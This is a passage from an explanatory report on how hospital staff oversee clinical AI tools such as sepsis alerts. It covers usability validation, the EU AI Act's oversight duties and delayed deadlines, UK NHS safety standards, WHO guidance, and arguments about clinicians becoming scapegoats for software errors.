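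For a sepsis alert, the critical tasks might include noticing the flag, opening the right patient's record, and telling a low score from a missing one. Suppose the developers show an early version to five nurses. A grey dash means the software has no score, but three nurses take it to mean low risk. The developers replace the dash with "No result" and test it again with other nurses. These early tests, called formative evaluations, can be small and informal because their purpose is to find faults while the design is still easy to change.

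The final test, known as human factors validation at FDA and summative evaluation in the IEC standard, uses the finished design. Participants should resemble the real users and have similar training. They perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions without help. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask participants what they were thinking.

The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so testing an alert for nurses and doctors would need at least 30. It sets no pass mark, but the supplier has to find the cause of each serious error and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk.

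Fifteen people are enough to reveal common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a share p of users would make a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is:

Chance of seeing the error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a usability test with 15 participants, the chance of seeing an error at least once is 79% if one user in ten would make it, and 26% if one in 50 would. The rarer error could still happen every day in a large hospital.

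The method also tends to miss automation bias, because usability tests mainly check whether people misread a screen or press the wrong button. A doctor who correctly reads a false sepsis flag and gives unnecessary antibiotics has made neither mistake. A supplier could find out how often this happens by including wrong outputs in the validation test, as Festor and colleagues did with their simulated doses. But a session of an hour or two would still provide little evidence of how staff respond after months of false alarms.

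### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets legal duties for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, usually the supplier, and the deployer, here the hospital.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients. The provider has to describe the oversight measures, so a hospital should know before installation what the provider expects of its staff.

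Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
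- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest item on this list, since even the trained physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice. The Act lets the provider choose the method, so either a general notice or a warning about a particular doubtful answer might count. Technical standards should eventually make the requirement more precise.

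Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the hospital must suspend it and inform the provider. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected staff and their representatives.

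Training alone does not meet the requirement for authority and support. The Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke, for example, had no authority over treatment. A European hospital with the same arrangement would have to decide whether the nurse or the physician oversees the system, and make sure that person can act.

### Which hospital tools count as high-risk, and when

Under the EU AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses, including assessing emergency calls, prioritizing ambulances and triaging emergency patients.

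The original Act would have applied these duties to the Annex III uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates and was in force by the end of July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and National Law Review confirms that the later one applies to medical devices.

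| Tool | Status under the AI Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call software, such as Corti's | High-risk, on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage software | High-risk, on the list; often also a medical device | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alert or dosing advice | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| No-show or operating-time prediction | Probably not high-risk | No date |

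As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet bind the suppliers or users of any of these tools. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay for the listed uses mainly to the lack of finished technical standards. The dates for medical devices may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform under which these requirements would largely stop applying directly to devices.

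EU device law already partly overlaps with the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible and to take account of users' training and working environment. But it places few duties on hospitals, and the AI Act would make the most difference there.

These rules do not cover the scheduling tools, because they have no medical purpose and are not on the list. Even if the Act applied in England, the English clerks who had a one-hour drop-in session and didn't know whom to call could not claim better training or support under Article 26. The rules might apply if a public hospital used a no-show score to refuse people appointments altogether, because the list also includes some decisions on eligibility for public healthcare.

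### The United Kingdom and the WHO

In Great Britain, the binding law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU rules and also require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on applying human factors to devices in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The guidance describes much the same process as FDA and IEC 62366-1, from early analysis to a final test with representative users. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they can use the process to show that they have met the law.

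The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards, which it treats as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs it. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use.

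DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess hazards on its own wards. A manufacturer might record in its hazard log that nurses could miss an alert. The hospital's log would have to cover the risk of this on a night shift when one nurse has 14 patients, and what the hospital will do about it. DCB0160 and its counterpart for manufacturers are not limited to medical devices, so they may also apply to scheduling software whose errors could delay care. Neither standard prescribes a test of automation bias, and the quality of a safety case depends a good deal on how much time the safety officer has.

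The World Health Organization advises governments, suppliers and health services on AI. Its 2021 report on the ethics of AI for health sets out six principles, the first being that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. A 2023 publication lists points for regulators to consider, such as documentation, risk management and testing. Neither is detailed enough for a hospital to determine whether a particular nurse can oversee a particular alert.

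### Who takes the blame

All these systems rely at some point on a person who checks the software. Critics argue that this person often has no real control but still gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the responsibility and protect the technology and its makers, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

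Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Green also concluded that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security. Tom Lawton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to medicine and warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, held responsible for its errors.

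Suppose a doctor on a night shift gets ten sepsis alerts, one of which is correct. Checking each patient takes eight minutes, and the doctor does not have 80 minutes to check all ten. The doctor dismisses the ninth alert after four seconds, but that patient has sepsis. The supplier can point out that the output was labelled as only an aid, and the hospital can cite its policy that the clinician has the final say. The log records who dismissed the alert and when, but not what else the doctor was doing.

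Defenders of human oversight can reply that the clinician does add protection. In the simulation, the intensive care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses that an automatic system would have given. Defenders can also argue that a well-written law does not leave oversight to the clinician alone. The AI Act requires the supplier to make oversight possible and the hospital to provide competence, authority and support. In the example, a hospital that gave the doctor ten alerts and no time to check them would arguably have failed in its duty.

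A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

This reply is more convincing about what the law should do than about what it does now. The relevant duties in the AI Act do not yet apply, and the Act does not specify how much time or how many staff the required support involves. It also gives the doctor no defence against a negligence claim, which is governed by national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate rules on liability for AI.

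Green proposes that an organisation should have to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could give its own staff a simulated shift with the usual number of patients and some wrong outputs, and count how many of the errors they catch. None of the rules described here explicitly requires such a test. FDA's special controls come closest, because they require evidence that users can interpret the results correctly where they work. But the manufacturer supplies that evidence once, before the sale, and the hospital later decides how many patients each nurse has.
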